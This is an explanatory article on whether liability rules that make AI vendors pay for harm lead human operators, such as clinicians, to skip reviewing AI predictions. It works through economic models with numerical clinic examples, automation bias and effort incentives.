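# Do human operators skip reviewing AI predictions when the vendor pays for the harm?

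## What is being reviewed, and who can be made to pay?

Hospitals, banks and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict things they cannot observe directly, such as whether an X-ray shows disease, whether a borrower will default or whether a defendant will reoffend. A person often makes the final decision, and lawmakers and managers count on that person to catch the system's errors. But checking takes time, and someone has to pay for the harm when an error gets through. Economists and legal scholars have begun to ask how the rules on who pays affect how much people check. If the vendor has to pay, it has a reason to build a more accurate system, but the person using the system may have no financial reason to check its predictions.

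The vendor is the company that develops and sells the system. The operator is the person or organisation that uses the predictions and makes the final decision. Review means effortful thought or checking by the operator after seeing a prediction and before acting on it. It is a narrow part of human oversight, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects.

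### A clinic and its tool

A clinic might buy a tool that predicts whether a treatment would be safe for each patient. If the prediction is "unsafe", the clinician does not treat. If it is "safe", she can treat immediately or first spend half an hour reviewing the patient's file. Sometimes a "safe" prediction is wrong, and the treatment injures the patient.

The case follows the model in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022). The vendor first sets the system's quality and price. The operator then decides whether to buy the system, sees a prediction, decides whether to review it, and makes either a safe or a risky choice. The safe choice brings no gain and no danger. The risky choice, which the operator makes only after a favourable prediction, may bring the operator a gain and may harm somebody else. For now, the clinic and its clinician count as a single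 operator.

The clinic's tool only advises. Obidzinski and Oytana distinguish advisory algorithms, which leave the final decision to the user, from performative ones, which gather information, decide and carry out the action. Performative systems, such as automated cars, are more often called autonomous. Autopilot has partly turned pilots into supervisors, who watch a process that is already running and may step in. A supervisor's attention can lapse, but the process never stops to wait for her decision, whereas the clinician has to make a decision for each patient and can skip reviewing the tool's prediction before she does.

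In practice, the line between advisory and autonomous tools is less firm. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) describes a decision-maker who holds formal authority over a decision but chooses not to think about it. The machine's prediction then determines the outcome, so the machine has what the paper calls real authority. A clinician who treats after every favourable prediction without further thought is in effect using an advisory tool as an autonomous one.

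### Checking the prediction and judging the case

Review can mean two things. The clinician might check whether the prediction is right, for instance by repeating a blood test or looking for a drug interaction that the tool missed. Or she might accept the prediction and ask whether the treatment is worthwhile for this patient, given their age, other illnesses and wishes.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish prediction from judgment. They define prediction as using available information to produce missing information. In judgment, a decision-maker works out what each possible action would be worth, which is necessary whenever nobody can write down all the aims of the decision in advance. In Obidzinski and Oytana's medical example, the prediction is whether a patient has cancer, and the judgment is whether this patient would benefit from an intensive and expensive treatment.

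Agrawal and colleagues added in 2018 that judgment was, at that moment, uniquely human. That claim is dated, and they closed by speculating about AI that learns to predict human judgment. The argument about liability does not depend on that claim. If the clinic's tool does not supply judgment and the clinician does not stop to form one, the clinician decides without any, even if other machines could supply it.

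Checking predictions and using judgment prevent harm in different ways, as a hypothetical example shows. A tool makes 100 favourable predictions, of which 90 are right, so its accuracy (φ) for these cases is 0.9. A clinician who treats all 100 patients injures ten. If she checks the predictions and catches six of the ten errors, she injures four. If she uses judgment instead, she finds no errors, but she might conclude that half of the patients would not benefit from the treatment. She then treats the other 50 and injures five, provided the tool's errors fall evenly across both halves.

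In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, review means exercising judgment, which lowers the risk only by making the risky choice rarer and does not correct the tool. Other researchers model review as checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who puts more effort into verifying an AI's output is more likely to detect an error, and redoes the task after finding one. The first few minutes catch the obvious errors. Further checking adds less to the chance of detection and takes more work, since it means recalculating the result or consulting an expert. The question of payment matters in both models because the operator bears the burden of review now, while the benefit is a prevented injury, possibly to someone else and at someone else's expense.

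### Who pays, and what that does to care

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. The injured patient is a third party who neither built nor bought the tool and, in the model, can do nothing to reduce the risk. Obidzinski and Oytana use α for the fraction of the harm that the operator must pay for, and the vendor pays for the remaining 1 − α. If an injury comes to €50,000 and α is 0.3, the clinic, as operator, pays €15,000 and the vendor pays €35,000. The clinic pays the full amount under operator liability (α = 1) and nothing under vendor liability (α = 0).

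The patient receives the same €50,000 under every split, as long as both companies can afford their shares. But the split changes what the vendor gains from a more accurate tool and what the clinic gains from a review, so it may change how many patients are harmed.

A vendor that expects large claims will raise its price, so the clinic pays for the harm indirectly. The model includes this effect. But the clinic pays the price before it sees any prediction, and the price is the same whether or not the clinician spends half an hour reviewing a patient's file. The higher price therefore gives her no reason to review the file, whereas having to pay a share of the damages would.

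Economists call this problem moral hazard, a term from the insurance industry. Someone with car insurance may be less careful about locking the car. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* points out that if the car is stolen, the insurer cannot tell whether the owner was careless or unlucky. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of that year's economics prize, traces the problem to a conflict of interests combined with difficulty in measuring behavior. Full insurance would do no damage if everyone took equal care whether or not they bore the consequences. Even with a conflict of interests, an insurer that could see every careless act could refuse to cover those acts and pay for all genuine accidents.

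Car insurers usually set a deductible, the part of a loss that the owner pays. The operator's share of liability plays the same role in the clinic. If the vendor is liable for all the harm, the clinic is in effect fully insured for decisions that it makes and the vendor never sees.

Obidzinski and Oytana treat judgment as a cognitive effort that nobody else can observe or verify, so they do not let a legal standard depend on it. In a follow-up paper, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (2025), they also say that a negligence rule cannot apply to the operator's effort. Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Even effort that someone can observe may be impossible to verify. A head of department may know that a colleague never reads the files, but if she cannot prove it to a court, the clinic cannot enforce a contract that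 depends on it.

Logs are limited evidence of whether a clinician reviewed a prediction. A log could show that the clinician opened a prediction at 10:02 and approved the treatment at 10:03, but an experienced clinician can judge a familiar case in a minute. A longer gap may only mean that the file was left open. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss the related problem of proving in court that a person overseeing an AI system relied on it too readily. They suggest that expert witnesses could check time stamps for signs of poor attention. They also think that a single decision will rarely be enough evidence, and that for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was.

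Results are a poor guide too. In the example above, 90 of the 100 patients do well without any review, and some patients come to harm despite one. The better the tool, the harder it is to tell from the result whether anyone reviewed the prediction. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) examines the consequences for an employer whose staff can submit an AI assistant's output unchanged. If pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the work, the cost of getting staff to make any effort at all grows without limit as the AI improves.

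The assumption that nobody can observe review is more plausible for judgment than for checking. A second blood test produces an invoice and a laboratory report, which a clinic, a vendor or a court can ask for, but they still can't observe whether the clinician gave the report any thought.

### Calculation and automation bias

People also skip review for reasons unrelated to who pays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People overlook signs of an error or regard the system's judgment as better than their own, and a liking for mental shortcuts makes both more likely. There is evidence of the bias in medical diagnosis, among other fields. The European Union's AI Act briefly defines it in its article on human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier find that definition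 adequate for lawyers but scientifically simplified.

Obidzinski and Oytana quantify the bias in their model as overestimation bias, meaning that the operator believes the tool's accuracy is higher than φ. They class this as a psychological mistake, which she may regret when she learns the facts.

A clinician who skips review by calculation makes no such mistake. She may know that one favourable prediction in ten is wrong, and how bad the injury is, and still treat without review because the vendor will pay. Telling her the error rate again will not change her decision, but raising α might. Training and better information are more likely to help a clinician who trusts the tool too much. One person can both trust the tool too much and skip by calculation, if she calculates correctly from an inflated belief about its accuracy.

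Huang and colleagues show that workers may skip review by calculation alone, even when they have no bias and know how good the AI is. In their illustrative example, a worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone, and the AI 65%. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 units of effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile, handing the task to the AI unchecked leaves the worker 1.1 units better off. The worker's expected result falls by 1.4 (ten percentage points of 14), but the saved effort is worth 2.5. The employer's expected result falls by 2.6 (ten points of 26), and it recovers only 0.75 because it bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, so it ends up 1.85 units worse off.

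This result comes from a model in which the gap in stakes is between worker and employer, rather than between operator and vendor. The same reasoning applies to operators and vendors, because the person who could check has less at stake than those who suffer from the error. The result also shows that the clinic may face its own moral hazard problem, because even if the law makes the clinic pay, the clinician who reviews the predictions may not have to.

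In real workplaces, calculation and bias are hard to tell apart. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people without suitable incentives to verify an AI's recommendations default to accepting them, even where their own judgment would have done better. This looks like calculation, but someone who saw only the acceptances could attribute them to bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, so making people answerable might make them more attentive as well as change how they weigh the decision to review. Not everyone trusts AI too much, however. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) cite research suggesting that radiologists make too little use of information from predictive algorithms.

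A skipped review can matter and still be rational. Agrawal and colleagues show that a person with limited attention can do best by leaving some decisions to the machine, including some that her own judgment would have improved, so that she can concentrate on the cases where thought is worth most. Cost can also justify skipping. In the invented example, a check that catches six errors in ten prevents, on average, €3,000 of harm per favourable prediction (0.1 × 0.6 × €50,000). A check that takes €5,000 of a specialist's time therefore costs more than it saves, whoever pays for the injuries, while one that takes €200 is well worth doing. Under vendor liability, a clinic that considers only its own finances would still skip the €200 check, because the whole saving goes to the vendor.

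Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight works only if the overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions, which include wanting to reduce the risk. The clinician may well have the first three, but the liability share can change her reasons for wanting to use them. Most clinicians presumably care about their patients and their reputation, so an operator moved only by money is a simplification, though a useful starting point. For such an operator, the questions are how much a review can cost before she stops doing it, and how often that limit is lower than it should be for the patient's sake.

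## When does a self-interested operator skip the review?

In their 2022 model, Obidzinski and Oytana calculated a cut-off, the highest review cost at which an operator who cares only about money still reviews a prediction. When the vendor pays for all the harm, the cut-off falls below zero, so she skips the review however little it costs.

### What the clinic stands to gain and lose

The model has two states of the world, which are equally likely before any prediction. In the good state the risky decision harms nobody, and in the bad state it causes harm h. For the clinic, the risky decision is to treat, and the bad state is that treatment would injure this patient.

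Treating also earns the clinic w with probability v and nothing otherwise. This would fit a clinic that is paid only if the treatment works. The gain in one state is independent of the gain in the other. A treatment can therefore both work and injure the patient, in which case the clinic still earns w. If the clinic does not treat, it earns nothing and harms nobody. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that h is larger than vw, so treating a patient who is certain to be injured is a loss for society.

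In an invented example, a treatment that works earns the clinic €10,000, and half of all treatments work (v = 0.5), so the average gain is €5,000. An injury costs €40,000. The tool is right 99% of the time (φ = 0.99). Because the two states are equally likely and the tool is equally accurate in both, 99% of its favourable predictions are also right. If injuries were rarer, or if the tool erred more often in one direction, the calculation would need the share of favourable predictions that are right instead of φ.

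A review costs k, which is the same for every operator in the model. By reviewing, the clinician learns what the clinic would earn in each state but not which state is the true one, so "review" here means judging the payoffs rather than checking the prediction.

Obidzinski and Oytana then assume that the clinic treats only after a favourable prediction. Given such a prediction, it always treats if the clinician skips the review. If she reviews, it treats unless she has found that the treatment would earn nothing in the good state. Her only choice is therefore whether to review. Obidzinski and Oytana considered making review compulsory before any risky decision, but left it optional because they wanted to study people who rely too much on predictions.

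A review can have four results:

| Gain if the prediction is right | Gain if the prediction is wrong | Probability | With v = 0.5 | Decision under the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | v² | 0.25 | Treat |
| w | 0 | v(1 − v) | 0.25 | Treat |
| 0 | w | (1 − v)v | 0.25 | Do not treat |
| 0 | 0 | (1 − v)² | 0.25 | Do not treat |

### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose the tool has made a favourable prediction and the clinician skips the review. The clinic treats and earns vw on average, whichever state is the true one. With probability 1 − φ the prediction is wrong, the patient is injured, and the clinic pays its share of the harm, αh. Its expected payoff is

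vw − (1 − φ)αh

Under operator liability (α = 1), this comes to €5,000 − €400 = €4,600.

If she reviews, the clinic treats only in the first two rows of the table. In the first row it earns w in either state. In the second it earns w only if the prediction is right. In both rows it still has to pay αh if the prediction is wrong. Its expected payoff is

v²[w − (1 − φ)αh] + v(1 − v)[φw − (1 − φ)αh] − k

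Under operator liability, the first bracket is €9,600 and the second is €9,500. Each has a probability of 0.25, so the clinic's payoff from the review is €4,775 minus the cost of the review, which leaves €175.

Subtracting the first payoff from the second gives the general result. The clinician reviews as long as k is no higher than

(1 − φ)(1 − v)(αh − vw)

A review makes a difference only if it stops a treatment, which happens with probability 1 − v. If the prediction was right, stopping the treatment doesn't change the clinic's payoff, since the treatment would have earned no money and hurt nobody. If the prediction was wrong, which has probability 1 − φ, the clinic avoids paying αh but gives up vw, the average gain from treating in the bad state.

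With the figures above, the cut-off in euros is 0.01 × 0.5 × (40,000α − 5,000), or 200α − 25. It is €175 if the clinic pays for all the harm and €75 if it pays for half. Both are small compared with a €40,000 injury because only one review in 200 prevents an injury.

In this model, a clinic that pays for all the harm takes into account everything that counts for society, so €175 is also the most that a review is worth to society. If half an hour of the clinician's time costs €100, the review is worth doing, but a clinic with half the liability will skip it. All of this assumes that the clinician knows how accurate the tool is. An operator with overestimation bias would use her own, higher figure in place of φ.

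### When the vendor pays for everything

Obidzinski and Oytana's Lemma 1 shows that the operator never reviews when the vendor is liable (α = 0). The operator reviews only if the cost of doing so is within a cut-off, which in this case is −(1 − φ)(1 − v)vw. That is negative for any tool that is sometimes wrong, and every review has a positive cost.

In the running case the cut-off is −€25, which comes entirely from the third row of the table. One favourable prediction in 100 is wrong, and for one patient in four the treatment would earn €10,000 in the bad state but nothing in the good one. A clinician who reviewed such a case would have to refuse the treatment. Without the review, the clinic would treat the patient and keep the €10,000, and the vendor would pay for the injury. Obidzinski and Oytana give a similar explanation, that skipping the review favours the risky decision, which on average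 earns the operator money.

There is a more general reason, which does not depend on the third row. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, which is about health policy, measures the value of perfect information by comparing the expected benefit of choosing after learning everything with the expected benefit of choosing on what is known now. Information has value only if it changes the decision. In the guide's example, a policy goes ahead if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes. A study that moved the estimate from 600 to 700 would be useless for that decision, however accurate, but one that moved it to 400 would stop the policy.

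The same principle applies in the model that Obidzinski and Oytana adapted. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, study a decision-maker who takes a safe action unless she has a reason not to. Judgment is useful to her only if it might lead her to take the risky action instead. Under the paper's assumptions about payoffs, if she has no prediction and finds that the safe action is better in one state, she has no reason to think about the other, because nothing she could learn about it would change her choice. By contrast, the clinician's default after a favourable prediction is to treat, so a review is useful to her only if it might lead her to stop.

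Under vendor liability, nothing the operator could find in a review would give her a financial reason not to treat. Treating earns the clinic either €10,000 or nothing, and refusing always earns nothing. Even if she learned that the treatment was certain to fail, the clinic would lose nothing by giving it. She can therefore decide to treat without reviewing the prediction. The argument doesn't depend on the tool's accuracy, so it applies equally to a tool that is right 60% of the time.

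But this argument implies that a review is worth zero, while the formula gives −€25. Free information cannot make someone worse off, on average, if she can ignore it. The €25 difference arises because the fixed rule makes the clinician refuse a treatment she would rather give.

### Letting the operator choose after the review

In 2025, Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledged that their decision rule is "not necessarily optimal" for the user in every case. They kept it because they consider it relevant to how people work with machines and modeling a user who chooses strategically would make the analysis much harder.

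The rule also affects cases where the operator pays for a small share of the harm. In the 2022 formula, the cut-off is negative whenever that share is below vw/h, which is 0.125 in the running case. If this floor were real, a law that made clinics pay for 10% of the harm would lead to no more review than one that made them pay for none of it.

Obidzinski and Oytana do not calculate what happens without the fixed rule, so the calculation below is new. It keeps their 2022 payoffs, but after a review the clinician chooses whichever decision pays the clinic more.

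In the first two rows of the table she still treats, because the clinic expects to earn at least €9,900 and to pay at most €400 in damages. In the fourth row she still refuses if α is above zero, because treating would earn nothing and might cost the clinic αh. Only her decision in the third row can change. Treating there earns nothing if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the clinic earns w and pays αh. She refuses only if αh is larger than w, which in the running case means a liability share above 0.25.

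Above that share she makes the same decisions as under the fixed rule, so the cut-off is the same as before. When αh is below w, a review changes her decision only in the fourth row. That row has probability (1 − v)², and refusing saves the clinic (1 − φ)αh on average. The cut-off becomes

(1 − φ)(1 − v)²αh

In the running case this is 100α euros. The two formulas meet at α = 0.25, where both give €25.

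| Operator's liability share (α) | Cut-off under the fixed rule | Cut-off with free choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −€25 | €0 |
| 0.05 | −€15 | €5 |
| 0.125 | €0 | €12.50 |
| 0.25 | €25 | €25 |
| 0.5 | €75 | €75 |
| 1 | €175 | €175 |

The calculation requires that the clinic would treat without a review and would still treat after finding a gain in the good state. Both conditions hold here by a wide margin.

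With free choice there is no floor, and any liability share above zero gives the clinician some reason to review, though it may be weak. A clinic that pays for 5% of the harm would spend at most €5 on a review, which buys very little of a clinician's time. Lemma 1 still holds, but the cut-off under vendor liability is now zero instead of negative. If the clinic pays nothing towards injuries, the clinician would be indifferent to a free review and would skip any review that has a cost.

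Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 model has no floor either, for a different reason. In their model, the risky decision never earns anything in the bad state, so a review that stops it gives up no gain. The user also chooses how much effort to put into the review. More effort makes the user more likely to learn the gain, but each further step is more burdensome than the last. Under their assumptions, the first step is almost no burden, so the user makes some effort at any liability share above zero, and none at zero, whatever the tool's accuracy. The floor in the 2022 paper thus looks like a by-product of its decision rule, while the result for vendor liability does not depend on that rule.

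The other half of the rule, that the clinic never treats after an unfavourable prediction, also restrains a self-interested operator. If she could ignore the tool, treating a patient it marked "unsafe" would bring the clinic vw − φαh on average. In the running case this is positive for any liability share below about 0.126. Under vendor liability the clinic would expect to earn €5,000 from each such patient, although 99 in 100 would be injured.

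This half of the rule is easier to defend as a description of how clinics work. Unlike the clinician's judgment, the prediction and the treatment both leave a record. A vendor's contract could therefore exclude treatments given against the tool's advice, and a court could establish whether the clinician followed that advice.

### When review means checking

The result is different if review means checking the prediction instead of judging the treatment. Suppose a second blood test shows with certainty whether the treatment would injure the patient, but not whether it would work. The calculation for this case is also new and also uses the 2022 payoffs.

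If the test reveals a danger, treating would earn the clinic an average of vw = €5,000 and cost it αh in damages. A clinician who considered only the clinic's finances would therefore stop only if αh were larger than vw. This makes the cut-off (1 − φ)(αh − vw) when the liability share α is above vw/h, and zero otherwise. The cut-off is €350 under operator liability, €150 when the clinic pays for half the harm, and zero when its share is 0.125 or less.

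So there is again a minimum liability share below which the operator won't check, even when it is free to choose. Below that share, the clinic would treat the patient even if it knew the treatment would injure them, so it has no reason to pay for the test. Few real clinics would behave like this. One that did would probably face more than ordinary damages if the laboratory report came to light, which might itself be a reason not to order the test. Still, the calculation suggests that a small liability share could lead an operator to consider whether a treatment is worthwhile without leading it to check the tool.

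Huang and colleagues get a floor from another source. In their model, a worker checks an AI's output and redoes the task if she finds an error. The benefit of checking, before subtracting the effort of checking, is the AI's error rate times the chance of detecting an error times what the worker gains by correcting it. That gain is her own stake in success times her chance of succeeding, minus the effort of redoing the task.

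In their illustrative example, success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Redoing the task takes effort equivalent to 2.5 units and succeeds 75% of the time, so correcting an error is worth 8 units to her (14 × 0.75 − 2.5). The AI fails 35% of the time, so a check that was certain to catch every error would be worth 2.8 units. If success were worth less than about 3.3 units more than failure, correcting an error would not be worth the effort, and she would not check even if checking took no effort. The example assumes that she has to redo the task once she finds an error, so below that threshold finding one would leave her worse off. If she could ignore the error, finding it would be worth nothing to her.

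### When a bad decision costs the operator money anyway

Lemma 1 also depends on the 2022 model's assumption that, apart from damages, the clinic earns at worst nothing from a treatment, which is also what it earns by refusing to treat. Agrawal and colleagues assume instead that the risky action can leave the decision-maker worse off than the safe one. Judgment can then be worth exercising for her even though their model contains no liability.

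When failed treatments are expensive, a clinic can have a strong financial reason to review predictions even if the vendor pays for every injury. Suppose that a treatment that does not work costs the clinic €1,000 in drugs and staff time. If the clinician treats without a review, the clinic earns €4,500 on average. If she reviews and then decides for herself whether to treat, it earns €4,972.50 before the cost of the review. She would therefore review at any cost up to €472.50, well above the €175 limit under operator liability when failed treatments cost the clinic nothing. Patients also benefit, although she is not reviewing for their sake. She treats half as many of them, so half as many are injured.

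An operator who loses money on pointless decisions may therefore keep exercising judgment under vendor liability. A bank is such an operator because it loses its capital when a borrower defaults, but a clinic that earns a fee for every treatment, whether or not it works, does not lose money on the pointless ones. Lemma 1 describes operators like the clinic much better than operators like the bank.

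However, the €1,000 loss gives the clinic no financial reason to check the prediction. As long as the vendor pays for injuries, the clinic expects to earn the same from a treatment whether the prediction is right or wrong. It would have a financial reason to check only if injuries also caused it a loss that the vendor's payment does not cover, such as damage to its reputation.

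## How does the cut-off move with liability share and AI accuracy?

Liability can also be split so that the vendor and the operator each pay something. For these splits, the cut-off from Obidzinski and Oytana's 2022 model, (1 − φ)(1 − v)(αh − vw), gives two simple results.

The cut-off rises linearly with the operator's share of liability, α. In the running case, where the tool is right 99% of the time, each extra percentage point of liability adds €2 to the most the clinic will spend on a review. The cut-off is proportional to the tool's error rate, 1 − φ, so it halves if the tool errs half as often.

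The table keeps the other figures of the running case: a treatment earns the clinic €10,000 half the time, and an injury costs €40,000.

| Operator's liability share (α) | φ = 0.90 | φ = 0.98 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | €250 | €50 | €25 | €12.50 |
| 0.5 | €750 | €150 | €75 | €37.50 |
| 0.75 | €1,250 | €250 | €125 | €62.50 |
| 1 | €1,750 | €350 | €175 | €87.50 |

Accuracy can easily affect the cut-off more than liability share does. A clinic that pays for a quarter of the harm and uses a 90% accurate tool is willing to spend more on a review than a clinic that pays for all of the harm and uses a 99% accurate tool. The table starts at a share of 0.25 because below that the cut-off also depends on whether the clinician can decide freely after her review.

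### The share that a €100 review needs

The formula can also run the other way. For a review that costs k, the smallest share at which the operator will do it is

α = [vw + k/((1 − φ)(1 − v))]/h

The second term in the square brackets is the cost of the reviews needed to prevent one injury. With a 99% accurate tool, one review in 200 prevents an injury, so at €100 per review the clinic spends €20,000 to prevent each injury. It also gives up vw, the €5,000 that the treatment would have earned on average. The clinic will bear this €25,000 total only if the injury would have cost it at least as much, which requires a liability share of at least 0.625.

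| Accuracy (φ) | Reviews per injury prevented | Cost at €100 each | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20 | €2,000 | 0.175 |
| 0.98 | 100 | €10,000 | 0.375 |
| 0.99 | 200 | €20,000 | 0.625 |
| 0.995 | 400 | €40,000 | 1.125 |

Free choice after the review lowers the first share to 0.10 and leaves the others as they are.

At 99.5% accuracy, no liability share is large enough to make the clinician review, since the clinic can't pay for more than all of the harm. Obidzinski and Oytana prove a general version of this that also allows for the vendor's response: above a certain review cost, no split of liability will get the operator to exercise judgment. A clinic that pays for all of the harm values a review as society does, and at 99.5% accuracy a review is worth only €87.50. The clinician is therefore right not to spend €100 on it, so the lack of review isn't necessarily a failure of the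 law.

A €100 review is worth its cost as long as the tool is right less than about 99.4% of the time. A clinic with half the liability stops reviewing at about 98.7%, so it skips worthwhile reviews between those two accuracies. Under vendor liability, it skips them at every accuracy up to 99.4%.

A small improvement in the tool can therefore hurt patients. Just below 98.7% accuracy, the clinician at the half-liable clinic reviews every favourable prediction, treats half the patients and injures about 6.7 for every 1,000 favourable predictions. Just above it, she stops reviewing, treats everyone and injures about 13.3. Nearly all of the extra treatments are useless, because a review would have ruled them out. The tool would have to reach about 99.3% before injuries fell back to their earlier level. Injuries also double when a fully liable clinic stops reviewing, at 99.4%, but there the saved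 review costs make up for the loss.

### Can better AI lead to more review?

Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) call the effect of accuracy on the cut-off "ambiguous". They write that higher accuracy shrinks the range of review costs at which the operator exercises judgment if her share of liability is large, and widens it if her share is small.

The second half of that statement makes no practical difference. Whether the cut-off rises or falls with accuracy depends on the sign of αh − vw, which in the running case changes at a share of 0.125. Below that share the cut-off is negative, and a lower error rate only brings it closer to zero. With a share of 0.05, for instance, it rises from −€150 at 90% accuracy to −€15 at 99%, but no review has a negative cost, so the clinician skips every review in both cases. If she chooses freely after the review, even the formal ambiguity disappears, because the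 cut-off for small shares, (1 − φ)(1 − v)²αh, falls with accuracy whenever α is above zero. A more accurate tool therefore always lowers the cut-off for operators who would review at some positive cost.

This assumes that a review costs the same whatever the tool's accuracy. A more accurate tool might also make review cheaper, perhaps by setting out the relevant parts of the patient's file. But the required share would stay the same only if the review cost fell in proportion to the error rate. If accuracy rose from 98% to 99%, the error rate would halve, so a €100 review would have to fall to €50.

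The cost of checking may well rise as AI accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses are high, accepts that higher accuracy reduces the judgment needed per item. But it notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so highly accurate output can cost more to verify. If so, greater accuracy lowers the cut-off while raising the cost of a useful check.

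### Believing the tool is better than it is

An operator with overestimation bias uses the same formula with too high an accuracy. Suppose the tool is right 99% of the time, but the clinician believes it is right 99.5% of the time. She expects half as many errors, so her cut-off halves, from €175 to €87.50 under operator liability. She will skip a €100 review that is worth doing, even though the clinic pays for every injury.

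A larger liability share cannot fix this. She behaves as if the tool were 99.5% accurate, and at that accuracy the cut-off is a share of 1.125, so the clinic would have to pay €45,000 for each €40,000 injury.

The same half-point mistake has little effect when the tool is 90% accurate. The clinician then expects 9.5 errors per 100 predictions instead of ten, and the cut-off falls by 5%. The effect depends on the size of the bias relative to the true error rate. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) arrive at the same ratio and note that it becomes very high when users with a large bias rely on a very reliable AI.

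The models don't establish whether real users' bias shrinks as tools improve, which is an empirical question. In one possible form of the bias, suggested in the 2022 paper, the operator's belief is a weighted average of the tool's true accuracy and the best accuracy that any investment could achieve. If perfect accuracy is achievable and the two weights are equal, a 99% accurate tool seems 99.5% accurate and a 90% accurate one seems 95% accurate. The bias then halves the cut-off at every accuracy.

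Distrust has the opposite effect. A clinician who thinks a 99% accurate tool is right only 98% of the time would pay up to €350 for a review worth €175. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) call this algorithm aversion and conclude that a fully liable user who underestimates the AI puts in too much effort.

### When effort is a matter of degree

All of this treats review as something the clinician either does or skips. In the 2025 model her effort, e, is the probability that she finds out what the treatment would gain if the prediction is right. If she finds that it would gain nothing, she does not treat. Effort therefore stops a treatment with probability e(1 − v), and the expected harm after a favourable prediction is

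(1 − φ)[1 − e(1 − v)]c

where c is the harm that the 2022 paper calls h. Extra effort reduces this at the rate (1 − φ)(1 − v)c, and the clinic keeps a fraction α of the saving. The clinician goes on until a little more effort would cost as much as she thinks it would save:

α(1 − perceived accuracy)(1 − v)c = marginal cost of effort

Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the marginal cost, the cost of slightly more effort, starts at zero and rises without limit as e approaches 1. A larger share of liability for the operator raises the left-hand side, so she makes more effort before the marginal cost reaches it. Higher accuracy lowers the left-hand side, because the injury she might prevent becomes less likely, so she makes less effort. At α = 0 the left-hand side is zero at any accuracy, so she makes no effort.

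The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses an invented cost schedule. Raising the probability by one percentage point costs the clinician €1 at 50% and €9 at 90% (a marginal cost of €100 × e/(1 − e), where e is the probability). Under operator liability with a 99% accurate tool, each point saves the clinic €2, so she stops at 67%.

| Operator's liability share (α) | φ = 0.90 | φ = 0.98 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.995 |
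|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 67% | 50% |

The value of 50% appears three times, each time with half the previous error rate and twice the previous share, because the equation multiplies the two. A vendor that halves its tool's error rate therefore weakens the clinician's motive to review exactly as much as a law that halves the clinic's liability. To hold effort steady, a lawmaker would have to double the clinic's share every time the error rate halved, and the share cannot exceed 1.

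However, effort should fall as the AI becomes more accurate. Obidzinski and Oytana prove that for a given accuracy, a fully liable user without bias makes the effort that is best for society. The decline from 95% to 50% along the bottom row is therefore a sensible response to a better tool, while the efforts in the rows above it are too low. With overestimation bias, effort is too low at every liability share. For example, a fully liable clinician who believes a 99% accurate tool is 99.5% accurate stops at 50% instead of 67%.

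The sudden jump in injuries also disappears when clinicians can adjust their effort gradually. At a half share of liability, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% lowers the clinician's effort from 67% to 50%, yet injuries fall from about 13 to 7.5 per 1,000 favourable predictions. The 2022 model produces a jump because its clinician reviews either fully or not at all. In a real clinic, injuries would probably change more smoothly because review costs differ among clinicians.

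In the 2025 model, using the tool at all reduces the user's effort. Without it, she has only a signal that is right half the time, and she bears the full liability because no vendor shares it. On the invented schedule, she would raise her effort to 99%.

### Choosing a less accurate tool

If accuracy weakens effort, someone who wants effort might prefer a worse tool. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies this choice for a principal, such as an employer, who can let either an employee or an AI decide. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, but the employee has to be motivated to find out what each choice is worth. When the employer wants that effort, it is more likely to let the employee decide, to invest less in the AI's reliability and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

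Their problem concerns authority inside an organisation rather than liability, but the same temptation to hold accuracy down can arise in the running case. With half the liability and €100 reviews, the clinician reviews a tool that is right just under 98.7% of the time, which makes it worth as much to society as an unreviewed tool that is right 99% of the time. Every tool between those two is worse than either. Above 99%, the more accurate tool is better even though nobody reviews it. This leaves out the cost of building the tools, but it suggests that holding accuracy down helps only within a narrow range, and that raising the clinic's share of liability would get the clinician to review without giving up any accuracy.

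Employers who pay for effort face a similar choice, because the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as the AI improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational manager may delay adopting the better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps staff engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

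*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* shows that if workers care only about expected pay and their pay is linear in the number of correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. The term k/((1 − φ)(1 − v)) in the required liability share grows in the same way, because in both cases the worker is rewarded for vigilance only when the AI is wrong. However, the liability share cannot exceed 1, while an employer can keep raising pay as far as its budget allows.

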